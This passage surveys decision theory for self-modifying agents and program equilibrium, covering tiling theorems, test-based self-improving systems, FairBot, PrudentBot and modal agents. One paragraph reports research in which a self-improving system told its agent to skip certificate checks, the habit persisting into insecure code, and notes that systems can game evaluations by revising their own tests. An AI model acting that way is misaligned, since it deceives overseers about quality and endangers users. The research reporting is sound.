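- **Action Coordination.** Consider all pairs of an ordinary action at o and any action at o′. The agent is certain that the action which looks best at o′ by itself also belongs to the best pair.
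- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from the description "at o′, whichever action belongs to the best pair" as it does from the best pair itself.

The proof compares m with the best ordinary action at o:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as a particular pair, made up of its look-alike at o and the forced action at o′.
2. This pair is worth no more than the best pair.
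3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action at o and "whichever action belongs to the best pair" at o′.
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this description with "whichever action looks best at o′".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do whatever looks best at o′, so the description adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action at o.

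So m is never strictly better. The agent has trusted its later choice without knowing what it will be.

Action Coordination excludes fewer agents than the assumption in an earlier version of the theorem, which was that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes its best action at another. In the button game, the earlier assumption fails even for an agent that expects to press green, because learning that the other press is red would make red the better choice. Action Coordination fails there only for agents that expect to press red.

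Most of the difficulty is in Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose that in the evening the plant's program values keeping the valve shut when the alarm sounds at 10, and values no other action more highly. It has not worked out what it will decide then, and values "whatever I judge best then" at only 7. It would rather rewire itself now to keep the valve shut than leave the decision open. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

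The agent must also hold expectations about its own expectations. The reflection principle of the previous section allows this up to a tiny error, but no program can compute the probabilities it requires. Allowing only one changed entry is also a severe limit. Demski and colleagues think it could be much weaker, though they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of changing itself permanently.

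### Allowing for error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a self-published paper by a mathematics PhD student who writes as Ed, relaxes the troublesome assumption by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to some amount ε. In the plant example, ε is 3. The proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, at line 3, and the later lines are exact equalities. The error therefore passes through unchanged, and a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by at most ε.

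For the agent to stop wanting to modify itself, ε has to shrink. Ed considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same pair of choices, estimates the value of each pair of actions and learns from the rewards. Under further assumptions, the average amount by which it falls short of the best pair tends to 0. Errors in lines 4 and 5 add to ε, so they must shrink on average too, and Ed gives two ways of ensuring this. One is to assume that what the agent does at o does not affect how likely it is to take each action at o′, together with a condition on which actions are best. The other is for the agent to keep trying every pair, but ever more rarely. This is safe because, by Fine-Grained Fairness, a self-modification is worth the same as its look-alike followed by the action it would have forced, so the agent can learn the value of modifying itself by choosing the look-alike and then taking that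 action.

These guarantees apply to long-run averages, so they allow any finite number of mistaken self-modifications. Even one could be unacceptable if the agent irreversibly removed its own safeguards. The argument also requires the earlier and later agents to share a single set of estimates, so it does not cover a successor that learns for itself, such as the faster program that was to take over the chemical plant.

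### Where the original probabilities come from

An updateless agent acts on its original probabilities, which is a problem if it starts out having done little thinking. The algorithm for logical induction described in the previous section eventually assigns good prices, but its early prices can be almost anything. An agent that judged all its later decisions by those early prices would be acting on arbitrary guesses.

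Demski and colleagues use a variation on Omega's game to explain what they would like instead. The coin is now biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would have done after heads with the same practice flips, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11, the point where the expected loss of $10 equals the expected gain of $100. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips that the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay, as in the original game. UDT thus ignores evidence only when doing so brings some advantage, and otherwise acts as if it had updated.

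An agent with limited time to think should treat the results of its thinking in the same way, but it is not clear what counts as an observation when its beliefs change through calculation alone, without new information from outside. The agent's entire list of prices could be the observation, but a sentence that states all of today's prices is longer than any sentence the market prices today. Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on learning the new prices. Ed's paper uses this construction. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, it would be enough for a tiling theorem about UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

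A follow-up paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions and instead assumes that any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as when a robot accidentally damages its own hardware. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026), he calls this an incremental improvement.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

In all these theorems, an agent has no reason to change because it already evaluates its options well. By contrast, self-improving systems in practice make many mistakes, and the engineers who build them must tell good changes from bad ones.

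Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 rewrites itself, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements. A language model proposes changes to the code of the agent it runs in, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, and those with higher scores are more likely to become the starting point for further changes.

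A test does not require the system to vouch for its successor's reasoning, so Löb's theorem does not apply. But a lucky score can make a harmful change look good, and a system that tries thousands of changes will see many lucky scores. The Statistical Gödel Machine, also from 2025, limits this risk by accepting a change only when the evidence for it is strong enough. One way to measure the evidence is a running bet against the claim that the change is no improvement. The system starts with a stake of 1 and compares the old and new versions on a series of tasks, multiplying its stake by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40. The system could therefore accept the change once the stake reaches 40, for which ten wins in a row would be enough. It may check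 the stake after every task, because the bound holds no matter when it stops.

The system divides a fixed error budget among a whole series of changes. With a budget of 5%, it might allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change stays below 5%. A looser standard that limits only the proportion of accepted changes that are bad is not enough here, because an accepted change is permanent and a single bad one can affect everything that follows.

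*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JPMorgan Chase, builds on this method. The system keeps its language model fixed and changes only the surrounding software and a small component that steers the model, recording a certificate for each change. On 52 programming tasks, it raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. These figures come from single runs and measure the combined effect of several search and checking mechanisms, so they are weak evidence of how well the certificates work.

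The statistical guarantees assume that the tasks and the scoring do not depend on the system being tested. A self-improving system may produce its own training data and even the evaluations it has to pass. The group notes that the bound is then no longer certified, and leaves it as an open conjecture that the bound still holds.

Passing a test is also weak evidence about qualities the test does not measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can modify both the agent that performs its tasks and the procedure it uses to improve that agent. They included tasks that could be solved by skipping a security check on website certificates. The system gave its agent a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure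 code on harmless tasks they had not seen before, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

The instruction survived because it did not lower the score on any later test. It would lower expected utility, provided that the agent's utility reflected the harm, but a test score can only approximate expected utility. Pu and colleagues point out that if the system can also revise its own tests, a higher score may mean only that the standard has changed. The system can avoid this by keeping the tests out of its own reach, but they then limit which improvements it can recognize.

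## How can looking for proofs make two programs cooperate?

Löb's theorem prevents a proof-based agent from trusting its successor, but it also helps two programs with different goals cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As before, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its opponent gets 0.

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even if they play only once. J. V. Howard later explained the argument by comparing the players to two good students who calculate the same sum and so must get the same answer. If the players must choose alike, they get either 3 each or 1 each, and both prefer 3. The usual reply is that neither player's choice affects the other's, so each does better by defecting. Knowing that the opponent is rational doesn't settle the matter,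 because the two sides of this debate disagree about what a rational player would do.

In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore considered a more concrete kind of knowledge, the kind that programs have when they exchange their code numbers before the game, so that each can examine how the other will decide. Binmore still thought cooperation was irrational, but others had begun to use the same idea to defend it.

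### Programs that recognize their copies

Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 independently proposed a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. The program can refer to its own code without containing a complete copy of it, the same way the sentence L in Löb's proof refers to itself.

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects against it, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither player can gain by switching.

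Tennenholtz rediscovered this program in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and generalized the idea behind it. Each player submits a program that can read all the submitted code before choosing an action, possibly at random. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

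Game theorists already knew that players who meet repeatedly can sustain many outcomes, because each can punish the other later for breaking an agreement. They call results of this kind folk theorems. Tennenholtz proved one for games played only once, in which programs can punish a player immediately because they see its code before they act.

A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it plays its best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because the best response to a defector is to defect. Suppose the players could produce certain average payoffs by randomizing independently. By Tennenholtz's theorem, some program equilibrium yields those payoffs if and only if each player gets at least its threat point.

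To sustain such an outcome, all the players submit the same text, which lists each player's agreed action and the punishment for each player who deviates. Every program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it takes its agreed action. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its threat point. For example, the text might require player 1 to cooperate and player 2 to cooperate with probability 1/2. Player 1 then gets 1.5 on average and player 2 gets 4. This lopsided outcome is an equilibrium because either player would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem does not determine which outcome the players will reach.

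Some outcomes require the players to coordinate their random choices. Suppose two programs want to use a machine that works only if exactly one of them uses it. If they randomize independently, sometimes both will try and sometimes neither will. Adam Kalai and colleagues showed how programs can avoid this, and Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) uses a similar method. In the simplest case, each player writes a random bit, 0 or 1, into its program. If the bits match, player 1 uses the machine, and otherwise player 2 does. The draw is fair as long as one player picks its bit at random, whatever the other does.

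Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which ensures that every program finishes. Fortnow allows any program but reduces a player's payoff slightly for every step its program takes, and a player whose program never finishes gets nothing. This permits equilibria in games that otherwise have none. Suppose two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins $100, and they split it if they tie. Without programs there is no equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a larger number. With programs, both players can submit one that names 1 against its counterpart, but runs any other opponent and names a number one higher than that opponent's. They split the money, and neither gains by switching to another program.

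### What goes wrong with copying and simulation

Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to his program's code would make it fail to recognize its copy. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the work by Barasz and colleagues, that Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. The two programs follow the same rule but would defect against each other.

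A program could instead have a list of acceptable opponents, but then its author would have to anticipate all of them. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* describes a program that recognizes similar programs as well as its own copies, so it can cooperate with more opponents. The most general solution would be to cooperate with any program that behaves in the same way, but no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs.

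Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". A program can include such a string and defect anyway. Filan says the strategy doesn't quite make sense, but thinks it can be better than nothing for a program that can do little computation.

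If two programs each run the other and copy what it does, neither ever reaches a decision, though this rule seems more natural than looking for proofs. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, avoid running the programs and instead ask which combinations of moves are coherent, meaning that each player's move agrees with the condition in its program. If both programs cooperate exactly when the other does, there are two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one program cooperates exactly when it defects, there are none. Coherence therefore does not always determine what the programs will do.

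### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A proof can establish what a program will do without running it, so two FairBots do not get stuck simulating each other. Vladimir Slepnev described the algorithm in 2010 on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as cousin_it. Barasz and colleagues published it under the name FairBot and credit him with the first proof that it cooperates with itself.

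Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof in PA. LaVictoire and colleagues treat it as a program with access to an oracle for what PA proves. A version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length is an ordinary program.

Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves A ↔ □A, so A is the kind of sentence Henkin asked about in 1952. Since PA proves □A → A, it also proves A by Löb's theorem. FairBot therefore finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates.

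This proof is short because the two players' moves are the same statement, which might suggest that FairBot, like CliqueBot, has to meet an exact copy. A longer proof shows that it does not. Suppose that FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 follow the same rule but have different code, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA proves each of the following:

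1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The proof exists, even though it may still look circular that each program cooperates because the other does. We can show this by adapting the proof of Löb's theorem. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose that L has a proof. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that L has a proof. From this and L, PA proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. We have now shown that if L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate, which is L. This argument can be carried out in PA, so L has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

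In *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a LessWrong draft, Slepnev uses a slightly different program, which cooperates if it can prove that both players will make the same move. The argument for cooperation is close to Howard's about the two students. Let S be the statement that two versions of this program make the same move. If S has a proof, both versions find it and cooperate, so S is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves S, and both versions cooperate.

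These results do not show that Rapoport was right about rational players in general. Barasz and colleagues stress that their setting is artificial, because the players exchange their code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations.

### Why the two FairBots do not both defect

If both FairBots defected, each would seem to be following its rule, because it would have no proof that the other cooperates. This is why van der Hoek and colleagues count mutual defection as coherent. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* expresses the worry in terms of possibility, where something is possible if there is no proof that it won't happen. A fair player defects exactly when it is possible that its opponent defects, so each player might defect because the other might.

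Henkin's sentence raised the same difficulty, and Löb's theorem resolved it. Two FairBots would both defect only if PA had no proof that they cooperate, and we have just seen that it has one.

Löb's theorem leads to cooperation instead of defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. To repeat the argument with D, the statement that both FairBots defect, we would need PA to prove □D → D. If D has a proof, then PA proves that FairBot 2 defects. But FairBot 1 defects only if there is no proof that FairBot 2 cooperates. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove both that FairBot 2 defects and that it cooperates. The argument for defection fails because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

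Two programs will both defect if each follows the opposite rule, which is to defect if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperate. If PA proves the statement D that both programs defect, each program finds the proof and defects. PA can prove this implication, □D → D, so by Löb's theorem it proves D, and both programs defect.

### What FairBot guarantees

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate, so it is unexploitable if PA is sound. This makes two FairBots a program equilibrium. An opponent can get 5 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so no program can get more against FairBot than the 3 that another FairBot gets.

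FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different systems. Suppose FairBot 1 uses PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and FairBot 2 uses PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent. The two systems contradict each other, but each proves everything that PA proves. So if PA proves that both programs cooperate, both will find a proof and cooperate. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both cooperate.

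However, FairBot 1 is exploitable because its system is unsound. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 will defect, but FairBot 1's system proves that it will cooperate, so FairBot 1 cooperates and gets 0. FairBots therefore need to share only some basic mathematics to cooperate with each other, but each needs its own system to be sound to avoid being exploited.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that it could exploit. CooperateBot always cooperates, and this is easy to prove in PA, so FairBot cooperates too. FairBot gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

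### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to keep FairBot's advantages while defecting against CooperateBot. It cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot. It requires PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Proving that FairBot finds no such proof therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, and PA+1 adds that assumption.

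PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because PrudentBot's first condition requires a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If the second search used only PA, it would never succeed for FairBot or PrudentBot itself, so PrudentBot would defect against both.

PrudentBot has four properties, assuming that PA and PA+1 are sound.

1. It is unexploitable, because its first condition requires a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates.
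2. It defects against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 does not prove that it defects, and the second condition fails.
3. It cooperates with FairBot. Let A be the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, and B the statement that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can check that this proof exists. The second condition therefore holds, and PA can prove that it does. Only the first condition remains, so PA proves A ↔ □B. By FairBot's definition, PA also proves B ↔ □A. From here, the proof for two FairBots shows that PA proves A ∧ B.
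4. It cooperates with itself. Let A now be the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can check this proof too. PA therefore proves A ↔ □A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.

PrudentBot's second search can use a system much stronger than PA+1. This lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs, because a stronger system can prove that more of them defect against DefectBot. It doesn't make PrudentBot easier to exploit, because the first condition still requires a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate.

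The table gives the score of the program on the left against each opponent.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against each of these five opponents. Two PrudentBots also form a program equilibrium, for the same reason that two FairBots do.

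### Should a program exploit one that always cooperates?

Binmore thought that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. PrudentBot does this by defecting against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, while FairBot cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues argue that if FairBot's behavior seems better, it is because we are imagining the programs as people.

Barasz and colleagues give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread the cold in return for the virus not mutating. Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they use it to argue that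 almost anything that seems to pursue a goal, from a virus to a government, could be playing CooperateBot in some such game, and that nothing in the game shows which players deserve consideration.

They allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict what the person would do and mutate accordingly, it would make sense to negotiate with it. If the person cared about the virus as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second exception also resolves the worry about exploiting a trusting person, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. A player who would regret the exploitation is not getting 5 for it.

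The table suggests another argument for PrudentBot. If everyone submits FairBot, a player can switch to CooperateBot without losing points, since both score 3 against FairBot. If enough players do this, others can score higher by switching to DefectBot, which scores 5 against each CooperateBot. If everyone submits PrudentBot, a player who switches to CooperateBot scores 0, so players have a reason not to switch.

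However, some opponents may reward cooperation with CooperateBot. For example, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot will give FairBot a payoff of 3 and PrudentBot a payoff of 1. Barasz and colleagues do not expect to meet programs that reward or punish such specific choices in practice.

PrudentBot can also treat a fair opponent as exploitable. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies its move. This program is fair in much the same way FairBot is, and the two cooperate. But it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, so PA+1 cannot prove that it always defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that requires certainty therefore defects. Its opponent copies the defection 99% of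 the time, so PrudentBot scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 on average instead of 3. Compared with FairBot, it loses almost as much here as it gains by defecting against CooperateBot.

Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If that threshold is 99% or lower, it cooperates with this opponent. But the programmer must choose the threshold in advance, and the program will still defect against an otherwise fair opponent that cooperates with DefectBot more often than the threshold allows.

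## How are the outcomes between proof-based agents computed, and is any agent the best?

The previous section used a separate argument for each match involving FairBot or PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues also give a general method for finding the outcome of any match between programs of this kind. Two of them wrote a program that implements this method, and they used it to check the paper's results.

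### Modal agents

The method covers programs whose moves depend only on what PA and the systems PA+n prove about how the opponent plays. Let [Z(X)] be the statement that Z cooperates with X. For every opponent Z, PA proves

- [FairBot(Z)] ↔ □[Z(FairBot)]
- [PrudentBot(Z)] ↔ □[Z(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DefectBot)])

The last part of PrudentBot's formula describes its search for a proof in PA+1. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, so it proves a statement exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it.

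A modal agent is a program with a formula of this kind, in which every statement about the opponent is inside a box. The formula of a rank 0 agent may refer only to how the opponent plays against the agent itself. The formula of a rank 1 agent may also refer to how the opponent plays against particular rank 0 agents, and so on. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula refers to DefectBot. The ranks ensure that every chain of references to third parties ends.

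CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but defects against a reworded version. A modal agent must treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they play the same way against everyone, even if their code differs.

The formula may also mention the agent's own moves, because the fixed point theorem can eliminate them. For example, Slepnev's variant of FairBot cooperates if it can prove that both players will make the same move. If x is its move and z its opponent's, then x ↔ □(x ↔ z). One solution is □z, because substituting it for x gives □z ↔ □(□z ↔ z), which is provable. The left side implies the right because □z implies □□z, and if z and □z are both provable, so is their equivalence. The right side implies □(□z → z), which implies □z by Löb's axiom. Since the solution is unique, Slepnev's program always makes the same move as FairBot.

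*Is there only one FairBot?* notes that other definitions also reduce to FairBot, and suggests that every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself may be FairBot. A counterexample is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, which is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself but plays differently. It cooperates with a program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, whereas the original FairBot defects because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

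### Working out a match

When two agents X and Z of rank 0 play each other, each one's formula defines its move in terms of the other's move. Substituting Z's formula into X's gives an equation in which [X(Z)] appears on both sides, inside boxes on the right. The fixed point theorem gives its solution, a formula without sentence letters that PA proves equivalent to [X(Z)]. For agents of higher rank, we first work out the matches against the third parties that appear in their formulas.

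For example, CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot's formula against it becomes □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤). The first part is always true and the second simplifies to □□⊥. On the chain of worlds from the first section, □□⊥ is false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot defects.

We can also compute the moves world by world, without first finding the solution formula. Every boxed formula is true at world 0, which determines both players' moves there. Those moves determine which boxed formulas are true at world 1, and so on up the chain. A boxed formula that becomes false stays false at all higher worlds, so each one changes at most once. The truth values of the boxed formulas at one world determine those at the next, so once a step changes none of them, nothing changes after that. If the match and the third-party matches it depends on involve b different boxed formulas, the moves settle by world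 b at the latest.

The table shows the moves of FairBot and PrudentBot at each world, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The last column gives their actual moves.

| Player | Opponent | Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | CooperateBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D |
| FairBot | FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |
| FairBot | PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |
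| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |

At world 0, where every statement counts as provable, both agents cooperate even with DefectBot. The last row depends on PrudentBot's match with DefectBot. Since [PrudentBot(DefectBot)] is □⊥, the second part of PrudentBot's formula becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true. This leaves Henkin's equation, [PrudentBot(PrudentBot)] ↔ □[PrudentBot(PrudentBot)], whose solution is ⊤.

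*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes ModalAgents, A. M. Berns's 2026 formalization of modal agents in the proof assistant Lean. ModalAgents places no limit on the length of proofs. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) formalizes the fixed point theorem for GL, also in Lean. If a proof in GL comes from a non-constructive argument about Kripke worlds, Lean cannot compute a solution formula from it. The outcome of a match can still be found without that formula, by calculating the moves up the chain.

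### Why PrudentBot asks about DefectBot

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party, because any agent X of rank 0 that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Let φ be X's formula, so that [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)]) for every opponent Z.

1. FairBot cooperates with X, so PA proves [X(FairBot)].
2. By condition 1, PA proves □[X(FairBot)]. By FairBot's definition, it therefore proves [FairBot(X)].
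3. A statement that PA proves can be replaced with ⊤ inside φ. PA therefore proves [X(FairBot)] ↔ φ(⊤), and hence φ(⊤).
4. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA also proves [X(CooperateBot)] ↔ φ(⊤).
5. PA therefore proves [X(CooperateBot)].

The agent X checks only whether its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably do, so X cannot tell them apart. PrudentBot can, because FairBot defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot does not.

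### Is any modal agent the best?

No program scores at least as high as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Against that opponent, X gets at most 1, while any other program that defects gets 5. In the early 1990s, Luca Anderlini and David Canning had already found obstacles to optimal play between Turing machines that can read each other's code.

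Modal agents cannot identify an opponent by its code, but they can still punish its behaviour. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1.

Something similar happens with any two modal agents that do not always play alike. Suppose X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against it. X's move against W stops changing at some world n, so PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. A modal agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will cooperate with X and defect against Y. To reward Y instead, it could look for proofs that its opponent defects against W. So if a choice helps an agent against one opponent, another opponent can punish the agent for it. A useful definition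 of the best agent would have to allow some losses of this kind.

Another difficulty is that matches between modal agents do not reveal every weakness. JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with that copy. FairBot uses the same test, so the two programs make the same move against any given opponent. Every modal agent must therefore make the same move against both, and none can exploit JustBot. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against all other programs gets 5 against JustBot, which gets 0. A standard that considers only matches between modal agents would rate JustBot and FairBot equally, although FairBot is unexploitable.

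Finally, for every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, some opponents are too slow to reveal that they would cooperate. WaitFairBot_K, where K is a whole number, cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent will cooperate. If PA+K is sound, the consistency condition is true and does not affect WaitFairBot_K's actual move. But an opponent that wants to prove that WaitFairBot_K will cooperate has to prove this condition too. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough. They leave out the proof because of its length, but the chain shows why the claim is true:

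1. PA+K counts as inconsistent at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone there.
2. An agent's move at any world depends only on the lower worlds. Up to world K + 1, the opponent therefore plays as it would against DefectBot.
3. Suppose the opponent defects against DefectBot at every world above n, and K is greater than n. It then defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K.
4. At higher worlds, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if its opponent cooperates at all the lower worlds from K up. It therefore defects there too.

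A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+m cooperates with WaitFairBot_K if and only if m is greater than K, so using a stronger system raises the limit on K but doesn't remove it. CooperateBot gets 3 against WaitFairBot_K for every K, but gets 0 against DefectBot.

These obstacles do not rule out every reasonable definition of the best agent. Barasz and colleagues suggest looking slightly beyond modal agents, for example at a program that cooperates with any opponent it can prove to be both unexploitable and willing to cooperate. The definition of "unexploitable" refers to all possible opponents, which a formula of GL cannot do.

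We could also judge pairs of agents. A strong Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no group of players can switch together so that some of them gain and none of them lose. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two players who both defect would do better by both cooperating. According to *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, one exists when each player submits a modal agent, for example if one submits FairBot and the other PrudentBot. Each player gets 3, and neither can get 5 unless the other gets 0. This standard does not identify a single best agent, because two FairBots also meet it. In other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot may have several outcomes they could agree on, and proof search alone does not determine which one they choose.

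### Proofs about one's own action

The agents discussed so far search for proofs about their opponents. An agent could also decide what to do by proving what would follow from each of its own actions, but Löb's theorem can lead such an agent to choose badly even when it has no opponent.

Suppose an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent searches for a proof of S in PA, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. The rule looks harmless, because a sound system should not prove that a $10 bill is worthless. But it leads the agent to take the $5:

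1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in classical logic.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's code, so it proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

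S is true of an agent that takes the $5, so PA has not proved a false sentence. The mistake is using S to predict what would happen if the agent took the $10. *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses its title as the term for low estimates like this one, which are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. The proof that makes two FairBots cooperate is self-fulfilling in the same way, but this one leaves the agent worse off.

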